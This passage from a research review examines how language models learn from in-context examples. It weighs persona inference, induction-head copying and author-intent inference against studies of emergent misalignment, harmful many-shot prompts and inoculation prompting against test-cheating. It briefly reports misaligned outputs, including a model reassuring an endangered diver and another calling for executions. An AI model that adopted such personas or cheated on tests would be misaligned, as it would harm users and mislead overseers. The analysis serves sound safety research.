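The six-fact threshold is unusually low. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used the same method and the same Llama model for fifteen other personas, from Charles Darwin to a generic Victorian spiritualist. On average, the model adopted the persona 10% of the time after six facts, 25% after ten and 50% after 32. But the rates differed sharply between personas, at 80% to 100% for the more famous characters and zero for more obscure ones. An ideal learner would also show some difference, because a famous person has a higher prior probability and a biography that makes more definite predictions.

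Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal representation of the facts had changed. They trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish true statements from false ones, then applied it to two kinds of false claim: those Darwin would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether", and those he would have rejected. After 32 facts, the classifier's scores differed slightly between the two kinds, but the claims Darwin would have accepted did not move into the range of true statements. The model could apparently speak as Darwin while still representing his mistaken beliefs as false.

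Facts about other people served as a control to test whether the facts had to be about the matching person. In the small Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the matching person separated the two kinds of falsehood. In Llama, facts about other historical figures had about three-quarters of the effect of facts about the matching person. But the Llama comparison used a layer where the classifier worked poorly on chat prompts, so the Qwen result is probably more reliable.

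Fine-tuning for emergent misalignment changed how Llama treated falsehoods more than fine-tuning on a historical character did. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, it raised Llama's scores for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28, while fine-tuning on a historical character raised the scores for his mistaken beliefs by 0.05. When challenged, the fine-tuned misaligned model defended its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the historical characters.

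These findings are consistent with the idea that models infer a speaker. In Andreas's encyclopedia, the network represented what an author believed without adopting it for every article. But the findings do suggest that a persona from examples can be shallower than one from harmful fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't run the same measurement with harmful advice in a prompt. Doing so would show whether misalignment from examples resembles the historical role-play or the misalignment from fine-tuning.

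Berczi and colleagues accept that personas from examples are "largely role-play". A reader who tried a similar prompt on Llama 3.3 70B got replies that described the task instead of answering in character, remarking that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. In those cases the model had identified the character but did not play him, so something other than identifying the character must have determined whether it took on the role.

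### Looking for the belief inside the model

If a model keeps a running estimate of who is speaking, researchers should be able to detect it before the model answers. *Persona Vectors* reports that a model's internal activity at the end of the prompt predicted how strongly its answer would express a trait. Marks and colleagues report that the same directions in this activity respond to both examples and fine-tuning, which suggests that both work partly through a shared set of character traits.

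Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, tracked such an estimate over time as a model read a story. They stopped the model after each sentence and asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. A linear classifier could predict the ratings from the model's activity recorded without the question in the prompt, and altering that activity shifted the ratings in the expected direction. This is better evidence for an internal belief than a fitted curve, because the researchers changed the supposed belief and observed the effect, although the belief was about the mood of a story rather than the identity of a speaker.

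*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to testing the speaker account. The prompt lists statements that one persona would make, and the researchers express the model's internal state as a mixture of vectors for several personas. If the statements serve as evidence about who is speaking, the mixture should start out spread across the personas and shift towards the right one as the list grows. The researchers report results from the layer where the right persona stands out most, which makes a positive result easier to get. The method also allows for more than two personas, so researchers could use it to compare a narrow character with a broad one.

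Another test of the account would be to prompt a model with the lists of numbers that passed on a fondness for owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) both define this effect, called subliminal learning, by what a model does after fine-tuning. A reader who judges speakers by the meaning of their words would learn almost nothing about the writer from the numbers, because an owl lover would be about as likely to write them as anyone else. The test would show whether in-context learning can pick up traits that such a reader would miss.

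### Results that fit badly

Harmful fine-tuning seems to blur the characters a model can play, as well as favour the bad ones. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. In all four model families, a given character's answers also became less consistent from one attempt to the next, and more so after insecure code. Costa and Vicente didn't test whether harmful examples in a prompt have the same effect.

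The chat histories that Liu and colleagues tested are a more direct problem for the speaker account. On that account, an earlier reply in an assistant message should be the best possible evidence of how this Assistant behaves. Yet harmful replies in that position had little effect unless the user asked the model to continue. Perhaps chat formatting restores the strong prior from training that the Assistant is well behaved. This is reasonable, since chat formatting weakened the influence of identical labels in an earlier experiment. But if the prior can change with the layout, the speaker account can explain almost any result.

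Researchers could limit that freedom by measuring the evidence separately. They could compare the probability a model assigns to each example after a description of a careless adviser with the probability it assigns after a description of an ordinary one. The ratio would show how much each example should shift the odds that the speaker is careless. Researchers would then need to fit only the prior, and one or two short prompts could supply it. If the resulting forecast failed on longer prompts, or on prompts that mixed subjects, the model would not be updating its estimate of the speaker as the account requires.

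## Copying as an explanation

A rival account, in its strongest form, holds that a model extends whatever pattern it finds in the prompt and infers nothing about who wrote the text or what anyone wanted. If five support replies open with "You're right", a sixth probably will too, and a model can predict this without representing an assistant who is eager to please.

Prediction training rewards copying because text repeats itself. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training text had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the passage.

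### An induction head, step by step

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described the best-known copying mechanism. It relies on attention heads, parts of the model that give each earlier token a weight and carry information forward from the tokens with the most weight. Take the text "Mrs Dursley waved. Mrs", and treat each word as one token:

1. A head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before.
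2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for positions that came after a "Mrs". It finds "Dursley".
3. This second head, the induction head, raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

Induction heads follow the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. When a token reappears, they predict the token that followed it before. This works for any A and B, including random tokens that have never appeared together, but it can also make predictions worse. When induction heads formed during training, Olsson and colleagues' model became better at completing "the Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

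Some induction heads also follow a looser rule, in which the earlier A and B only have to be similar to the new ones. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "March snake: 0", where the number depended on the kinds of words. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same kinds of words. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced their ability to use context, but Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence for large models.

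### Wrong answers, layer by layer

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) examined the internals of models as they copied wrong answers. The examples came from fourteen classification datasets, with labels that were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way. After 40 wrong examples, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 points less accurate than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples implied, so it was copying and not just making more random errors.

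To see when this happened, they converted the model's activity after each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same after correct and wrong examples. From a certain "critical layer" on, it rose after correct examples and fell after wrong ones. They then removed parts of the later layers, with these effects on average accuracy in percent:

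| Model | Wrong examples, full model | Late layers removed | Only late attention heads removed | Correct examples, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 65.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 61.7 |

In GPT-J, removing the late layers recovered about 10 of the 28 points, and removing only the attention heads recovered about as much. The effect was small in GPT2-XL and within the margin of error in GPT-NeoX. The idea that a model computes the right answer and then overrides it therefore explains only part of the damage, mostly in GPT-J.

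Halawi and colleagues also used a toy task, in which vegetables, for instance, had the label "sport", to search GPT-J for attention heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples of the same kind as the new input. Removing the top five heads, about 1% of the model's heads, narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones by an average of 38.9% across the fourteen real datasets. Removing five random heads made little difference.

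This is good causal evidence for copying, though about 60% of the gap remained. But the copying is not purely literal, because these heads match "beet" with "garlic", which requires some information about what the words mean.

### Random and flipped labels

Two older experiments seem to give conflicting evidence on whether models copy labels at all. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six models 16 examples each and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. A model that copied the label of the most similar example would have done no better than guessing.

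The models did depend on the examples for other things. When Min and colleagues used random English words as labels, performance fell by a further 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label directly. The models apparently used the examples to identify which words could be answers, and chose between them using what they had learned in training. This leaves copying with a smaller role, in setting the format and vocabulary.

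The main result has exceptions. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that flipped labels usually hurt performance significantly in models that could otherwise do the task.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) labeled every positive review in the examples "negative" and every negative one "positive". The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with swapped ones, so it mostly followed the examples rather than the usual meaning of the words. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

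These results are compatible. Random labels contain no consistent pattern to copy, so a model relies on its training, while swapped labels form a consistent pattern that a large enough model can follow. But following swapped labels doesn't prove that a model is copying, because a model that inferred that the author uses the two words backwards would give the same answers.

Fine-tuning affected how closely models followed swapped labels. With swapped labels, Google's base model PaLM scored as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version never scored below chance. A later study, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), found that larger models were more easily swayed by swapped labels in chat versions also.

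### Heads that match meanings

Newer studies attribute less of learning from examples to literal copying. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which produce a compact encoding of the task, an idea introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more. Many of the function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

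Şahin and colleagues tested whether models must learn to copy before they can learn other tasks from examples in a prompt. They trained two models with a billion parameters each, one in the usual way and one with a training loss that left out tokens it could have predicted by copying. The second model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences. But on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing those of Greece and China, it scored 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples contained the right answer, the second model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

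Literal copying still matters where the text has no meaning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two small models could only guess at arbitrary sequences once their induction heads were removed. Models can also copy meaningful text by a second route. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. After they disabled 32 of the heads that copy single tokens, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it would normally have repeated exactly.

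*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces the path from examples to answer in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt had up to twelve sentences, each with a label such as "foo" or "bar". In the middle layers, some attention heads write the class of each sentence into the position of its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety later heads find the labels of sentences of the same class and copy them. These later heads are in effect induction heads that match a class instead of a token.

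To separate copying from word meaning, Gao and Gao used labels that described the sentences, such as "animal" and "food", and then swapped them. The margin M is the log-probability of the label the examples call for, minus that of the other label. This gives

R = (M_normal + M_swapped) / 2

P = (M_normal − M_swapped) / 2

where R is the part of the margin that follows the examples and P is the part that follows what the words mean. In nats, the results for Qwen3 models were:

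| Model | R | P | Margin with swapped labels (R − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, base | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion, base | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion, base | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion, base | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |
| 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.55 |

Both parts grow with size, but R grows faster. With swapped labels, the smallest model splits probability evenly between the two labels, while the largest base model assigns the examples' label nearly three times the probability of the other. This is the trend that Wei and colleagues reported, within a single family of models.

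Post-training multiplied both parts by about 2.5 and hardly changed their ratio. In the tuned version, 189 copying heads that Gao and Gao had identified in the base model were still enough to preserve 79% of R. However, the labels were all harmless, so we can't tell what the circuit does when copying conflicts with a refusal.

### Where copying works and where it struggles

Copying alone explains several of the earlier results, such as models answering "cat" after seeing only that label, or repeating a wrong option or a failed tool call. In each case the output was already in the prompt, so a theory about the speaker would add nothing to the explanation.

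Harmful advice on topics unrelated to the examples is harder to explain by copying. After harmful demonstrations, the Gemini model that Liu and colleagues tested advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their social support and adapt by "sink-or-swim". The prompt would have contained no earlier answer about loneliness for an induction head to copy.

Literal copying can also only partly explain why the same answers had almost no effect when the prompt presented them as documents. In the demonstrations, the same marker comes before every answer and again at the end of the prompt, which gives an induction head something to match. The documents have no such marker. But a request to continue in the same style made the documents more harmful than the demonstrations, although it gave the induction head nothing new to match. And the harmful replies in the chat histories had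 little effect without a request, although each followed the same kind of marker as the reply the model was about to write.

The copying account could add a switch that turns copying on or off. Gao and Gao found one in their models, where the copying heads tend to attend to the first token of the prompt and copy little if no label has appeared twice. They also trained small models from scratch, and these developed such a switch only when training penalised copying from prompts without repeated labels. Chat training might similarly penalise continuing a document unasked and reward continuing it when a user asks. That would explain the framing results, but nobody has found a switch that responds to framing.

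### Copying a reckless tone

Copying might also explain how examples affect answers on unrelated topics, if models can copy abstract features. If attention heads can match a class of sentence or the meaning of a word, perhaps they can also pick up a reckless tone from the examples and apply it to a question about loneliness.

Some direct evidence supports this. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) measured how four demonstrations of a trait changed a model's internal activity, and averaged the change over 40 questions. Subtracting this average, with the demonstrations still in the prompt, removed the whole gain in the trait. The demonstrations evidently increased the trait through much the same shift whatever the question, as a copied tone would. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that boosting certain attention heads in one layer of an instruction-tuned Gemma model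 was enough to increase a trait's expression, though that experiment didn't use demonstrations.

Copying a tone can also explain a result that seemed to show that the model infers a speaker who is almost never right. Gemini 3 Pro's misalignment rate fell from 24.2% to 7.9% when a quarter of the false answers became true, and to 1.6% when half did. Suppose that a model averages the tone of its examples, so that the log-odds of a misaligned answer rise in proportion to the share of false answers among them. Assuming a rate of 0.2% without examples, this gives 8.2% with a quarter true and 2.5% with half true, which is close to the measured rates. The fit is worse for Grok 4, where the same calculation gives 3.2% and 1.3% but the measured rates were 6.4% and 2.5%.

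Reckless answers to new questions barely distinguish copying a reckless tone from inferring a reckless persona, since both accounts predict them. The same mechanism could also underlie both. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes each example as contributing its own part to a function vector, with attention setting the weights. If those parts add to the log-odds of an answer, the result has the same form as Bayes' rule, and a model could infer a speaker through attention heads that copy abstract features.

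A model that copies the examples' tone can pick up only what they contain, while a model that adopts a persona also takes on traits the examples don't display. The facts about Hitler's life contained no political opinions, yet they made Llama's answers to open questions much less aligned. The model could only have copied his opinions by first identifying him, as the persona account proposes. Copying also gives no obvious reason for models to adopt famous characters more readily than obscure ones.

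It is less clear whether copying or a persona explains harmful advice. When given reckless financial answers and asked to continue, Grok called for executing all criminals. That could be recklessness applied to a new subject, or cruelty that was absent from the financial answers. Researchers could test this by adding the average shift from examples of reckless financial advice to a prompt without examples, then asking questions that a cruel model and a careless one would answer differently. Copying the tone should produce only careless answers, while a persona might produce cruel ones as well.

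## Examples as a sign of what their author wants

A third account of how models read examples is that a model takes them as a sign of what the prompt's author wants and tries to provide it. In the shop's case, that author is the developer, who picked the five replies and put them in the prompt. The support staff wrote the replies, so a question about what kind of assistant writes such replies is about them, not the developer.

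Authors often rely on this. Someone who gives a model a finished table of sprint records expects it to assume that he wants those columns. The same reasoning can extend to a trait he never thought about:

1. The author chose these examples.
2. He therefore probably chose any trait that all of them share.
3. He therefore wants new answers to have that trait.
4. A helpful model therefore supplies it.

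In their written reasoning, models sometimes treat examples as a sign of what the user wants. Gemini, for instance, chose the option with the black square because the user seemed to want it.

The account also explains why harmful replies in a chat history had little effect until the user asked the model to continue, a result that was hard to explain with the idea that models infer a speaker. A user doesn't choose the assistant's earlier replies, so they are poor evidence of what the user wants. The running-total task is harder to explain this way, because models kept making more mistakes after seeing wrong sums, and hardly any user wants wrong sums.

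### How the examples got into the prompt

The same examples can support different conclusions, depending on how someone chose them. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes three possibilities.

In weak sampling, someone picks items without regard to the rule and then labels them correctly. Suppose the items are numbers up to 100, and 2, 16 and 4 get the label "yes". The rules "even numbers" and "powers of two" then fit the labels equally well.

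In strong sampling, someone draws at random from the items that fit the rule. If |h| items fit rule h, the probability of drawing a particular series of n examples is

P(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only 7 powers of two, so the three examples favour powers of two by (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1. Psychologists use the term "size principle" for this preference for the smallest rule that fits the examples. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) describe the intuition that seeing only powers of two would be a suspicious coincidence if the rule were "even numbers".

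In pedagogical sampling, a teacher picks the examples that will best lead a learner to the rule:

P_teacher(examples | h) ∝ P_learner(h | examples)^α

When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit. As α grows, he picks the most helpful ones more often. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with the sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. If the rule is "even numbers", random draws with replacement would produce either set equally often, but a teacher would avoid {2, 2, 2} because a learner would probably conclude that the rule was "the number 2".

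A careful teacher varies whatever doesn't matter in his examples, so a trait they all share is probably part of the lesson. This is the strongest argument that an author chose a shared trait, but it holds only if the author took that care.

### People as teachers and learners

People choose differently when they teach. Ho and colleagues had participants move through a grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner would do after watching them. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took the route that best distinguished their goal from the others. Those showing a partner took it on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. In a second experiment, with safe and dangerous coloured tiles, people who were teaching went out of their way to cross safe tiles, and sometimes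 looped back and forth over them.

Learners also draw stronger conclusions from examples when they believe a teacher chose them. In one of Shafto and colleagues' experiments, learners guessed a hidden rectangle from two points. People who were teaching strongly preferred to put points inside the rectangle, near its corners. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

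The researchers' software, not a teacher, had generated the learners' points by placing a few basic patterns at random. The learners who trusted the supposed teacher were therefore wrong to infer that someone had chosen the points carefully.

Infants may do something similar. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment by Topál and colleagues on babies who keep searching box A for a toy that is now under box B. In the usual version, the adult calls the baby's name and looks back and forth between the baby and the box. Without these signals, ten-month-olds made the mistake significantly less often. Babies who appear to be blindly following a pattern may partly be responding reasonably to someone who seems to be teaching.

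But adults don't always reason as the theory predicts. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when they knew the examples came from within the category, but still not consistently.

The order of examples can also carry information. According to *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people who teach text-matching rules by example give their examples in clusters, which a learner can use. Some order effects in language models might therefore be sensible responses to how people usually write, though this wouldn't explain a preference for whichever label came last.

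### A careless developer and a trusting reader

Suppose one developer in 20 wants the shop's model to concede to every customer, and the others have no view. A careful developer who wants this shows only replies that concede. A careful developer with no view varies the replies, so each has a 50% chance of conceding. A careless developer, whatever he wants, takes the replies from a folder where 95% concede because most of the complaints were justified.

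The table shows how likely a reader should think it is that the developer wants universal concession, after seeing only replies that concede:

| Replies | Reader assumes a careful developer | Reader assumes a careless developer | Reader thinks both equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| 5 | 63% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 98% | 5% | 12% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 5% | 17% |

With five replies, a careful developer with no view would produce this pattern one time in 32. The odds that he wants concession therefore rise from 1 to 19 to 32 to 19, a probability of 63%. A careless developer would produce the pattern 77% of the time (0.95⁵) whether or not he wanted it, so we can't infer his wishes from the replies.

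After the same five replies, a reader who acts on the developer's more likely wish would concede to a mistaken customer under the first assumption and politely correct the customer under the second. If the reader assumed a careless developer was careful, the examples have passed on a norm that nobody intended. Adding more replies from the same folder only makes the reader more confident in the mistake. But a reader who allows an even chance of carelessness mostly avoids this mistake, because carelessness explains the pattern so well.

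The five replies also suggest that the developer wasn't careful. In the rectangle experiment, teachers choosing points outside the rectangle nearly always put them close to its edge, where they would rule out the most alternatives. The equivalent for the shop is an example with a mistaken customer. A careful developer would have included one whether he wanted the model to concede to such customers or correct them. None of the five involves a mistaken customer, so this developer probably wasn't thinking about such cases.

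### Which assumption is safer

*Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) covers systems that write a program from example inputs and outputs. The more sophisticated ones are designed on the assumption that users choose examples to distinguish the program they want from other programs.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. They imagine a robot that watches a person to learn whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere uses it half the time, while a person who is teaching always uses it, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone stay on the pavement. If it assumes the person is just walking, it should put the chance that grass is forbidden at two in three. If it assumes the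 person is teaching, it will be certain that grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan proved a general ranking for tasks where the person and the robot share a goal. Write H₀ for a person who just does the task and H₁ for one who teaches, R₀ for a robot that expects no teaching and R₁ for one that expects it, and U for their shared payoff. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer two inequalities hold because R₁ is the best response to H₁ and R₀ is the best response to H₀. The middle one holds because teaching helps even a robot that doesn't expect it. The worst combination is a robot that expects a teacher and a person who isn't teaching. A trusting reader of a careless developer's prompt is in the same position as that robot.

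They then tested this on Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile demonstrations. As predicted, the robot did worse when it wrongly assumed a person was teaching than when it wrongly assumed they weren't. To their surprise, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't significant. They suspected this was because people vary too much in how they teach, but having the robot estimate how much each person was teaching didn't change the result.

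A language model differs from these robots, and its training may reward something other than correctly guessing what the author wants. But if prompts are often as casually written as the shop's, the result is a reason to train models to read less into examples.

### Do language models tell chosen examples from random ones?

There is very little direct evidence. No published experiment seems to have given a language model the same examples twice and changed only the explanation of how someone picked them, but three studies are closely related.

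Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the size principle on five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. The prompt said that a computer program had produced certain numbers and asked whether it would also produce another. People increasingly favoured the narrowest rule as they saw more numbers. The models mostly didn't, and Llama answered "yes" to 85% of the questions, while people did so for 24%. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, such as being even or a perfect square, GPT-4o behaved much like a person. It could evidently detect a suspicious coincidence among the numbers, but didn't do so without the list. This suggests that these models, which are now old, infer less from a set of examples than people do. However, the numbers came from a program, which has no wishes, and the researchers didn't vary how it chose them.

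*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar gap. When people learn that flies have some property, they think that bees probably have it too, but they become less sure on hearing that orangutans also have it. The orangutan example suggests that the property has nothing to do with being an insect. In people, such effects depend partly on their assumptions about where the facts came from. GPT-4 did not match people on this pattern, though it did on most others.

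Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, varied intention, but with answers instead of examples. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image, then saw another player's answer. The prompt described this answer either as advice or as something the model had secretly seen. Both models moved their estimates further towards the answer when they had seen it secretly, as people do. They also moved them further when the two players shared rewards than when they competed.

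So models can take a motive into account when the prompt states it plainly. They did much worse with real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, where their judgements had a correlation below 0.2 with those of an ideal reader, compared with above 0.78 for non-reasoning models in simple scenarios. Reminding them to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives helped substantially. Prompt writers rarely explain how they chose their examples, so prompts with examples probably resemble the harder case.

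The missing experiment would be easy to run. One version of the shop's prompt could introduce the replies with "I picked these five to show you how we answer customers", and another with "These are the last five replies we sent". Researchers would then count how often the model concedes to mistaken customers under each version. The introduction should make little difference if models only copy, since the replies are identical, or if they infer a speaker, since the same staff wrote them. There is a clear reason to expect more concessions after the first introduction only if models use the examples to infer what the developer wants. A third version with an uninformative introduction would show what the model does by default.

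### When the purpose is stated

Fine-tuning experiments provide better evidence that a stated purpose changes what a model learns. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code did not make it broadly misaligned when users in the training data had asked for the code for a class, which was an innocent reason for writing it.

Inoculation prompting deliberately applies this idea by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. In a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models learning to cheat on programming tests from training data that contained cheats. They changed the training prompts to ask for code that works only on the given test cases and fails on other inputs. Across four settings, models trained this way learned less of the unwanted behaviour and about as much of the wanted skill. Requests that brought out more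 of the behaviour before training worked better.

If a model infers what the author wants, a prompt that asks for a cheat accounts for the cheat in the answer, which is then no sign that anyone wants cheating in general. But other explanations work just as well. A model that infers what kind of person is speaking would also stay well behaved, because someone who writes insecure code for a class isn't malicious. And, as Tan and colleagues proposed, training has less to change if a request already produces the behaviour. This last explanation fits the finding about stronger requests particularly well, and doesn't require the model to infer anyone's wishes.

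The protection is also incomplete. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Tan and colleagues reduced misalignment on standard tests by adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 in the same way and found that it still gave misaligned answers under several harmless system prompts. A model that had learned to be malicious only when asked would have behaved well under all of those prompts, so the training must have tied the behaviour to something broader than an explicit request for malice.

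The nearest equivalent in a prompt is to explain the trait beside the examples. The shop's developer could add: "All five of these customers were right. Correct customers who are mistaken." The first sentence explains why every reply concedes and the second is an ordinary instruction, so they should be tested separately. Results from Si and colleagues give some reason to expect an effect in current models. When they added an instruction to ambiguous examples, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model followed the intended rule much more often, but the base model didn't. Perhaps models learn to infer what the author wants mainly during fine-tuning.

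### A trait chosen for some other reason

Even a careful author may choose examples that share a trait without wanting that trait everywhere. The developer might have deliberately picked replies that concede because the shop was clearly at fault. He would then want concessions only for customers who deserve them. Or he might have picked the replies for their accuracy and friendly tone, and they also conceded because the friendliest accurate replies tend to go to customers who are right.

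Sometimes the author wants the opposite of what the examples show, as when a prompt labels them as mistakes to avoid. A researcher may also paste in bad answers to see how a model reacts. How a model should respond to a trait in the examples therefore depends on why the author chose it, and the examples alone may not be enough to tell.

### Inferring a wish without granting it

A model that correctly infers what the author wants still has to decide whether to do it. The idea that a helpful model simply supplies the trait leaves out that decision.

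When only the author's interests are at stake, the model can weigh the possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that he wants the trait, b the benefit of supplying it if he does, and c the cost if he doesn't. Supplying it is worthwhile when p·b is greater than (1 − p)·c, or

p > c / (b + c)

For formatting, c is close to zero, so the model may as well follow the examples. For a third year of warranty, suppose b is £10 of goodwill and c is £90 in repairs. The model should then concede only if it is more than 90% sure that the author wants it to. The trusting reader in the table is only 63% sure after five replies, so even that reader should correct the customer. In a chat, the model could also ask what the author wants, but that is impractical for a system answering thousands of customers on its own.

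A model should not adopt a trait from a prompt's examples if the trait would harm someone else, even when the author wants it to. An employer who fills a prompt with decisions that favour men may want the model to favour men too. The model should refuse even if it correctly infers this. It should also refuse to follow a prompt with hundreds of harmful answers, even though the author almost certainly included them deliberately and wants more.

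Accidents and attacks therefore call for different remedies. Better inference would help with accidents, where the model infers a wish the author doesn't have. In an attack, the model may already infer the wish correctly, and better inference could make the model easier to exploit unless it is also willing to refuse. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have had this second problem when it recognised the danger to the scuba diver but reassured him anyway.

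In such cases, a good reader would take the inferred wish into account without obeying it. A model that notices every example is reckless could reasonably be more careful with its next answer. It could also mention the pattern, so that an author who had pasted in bad examples by mistake could replace them.
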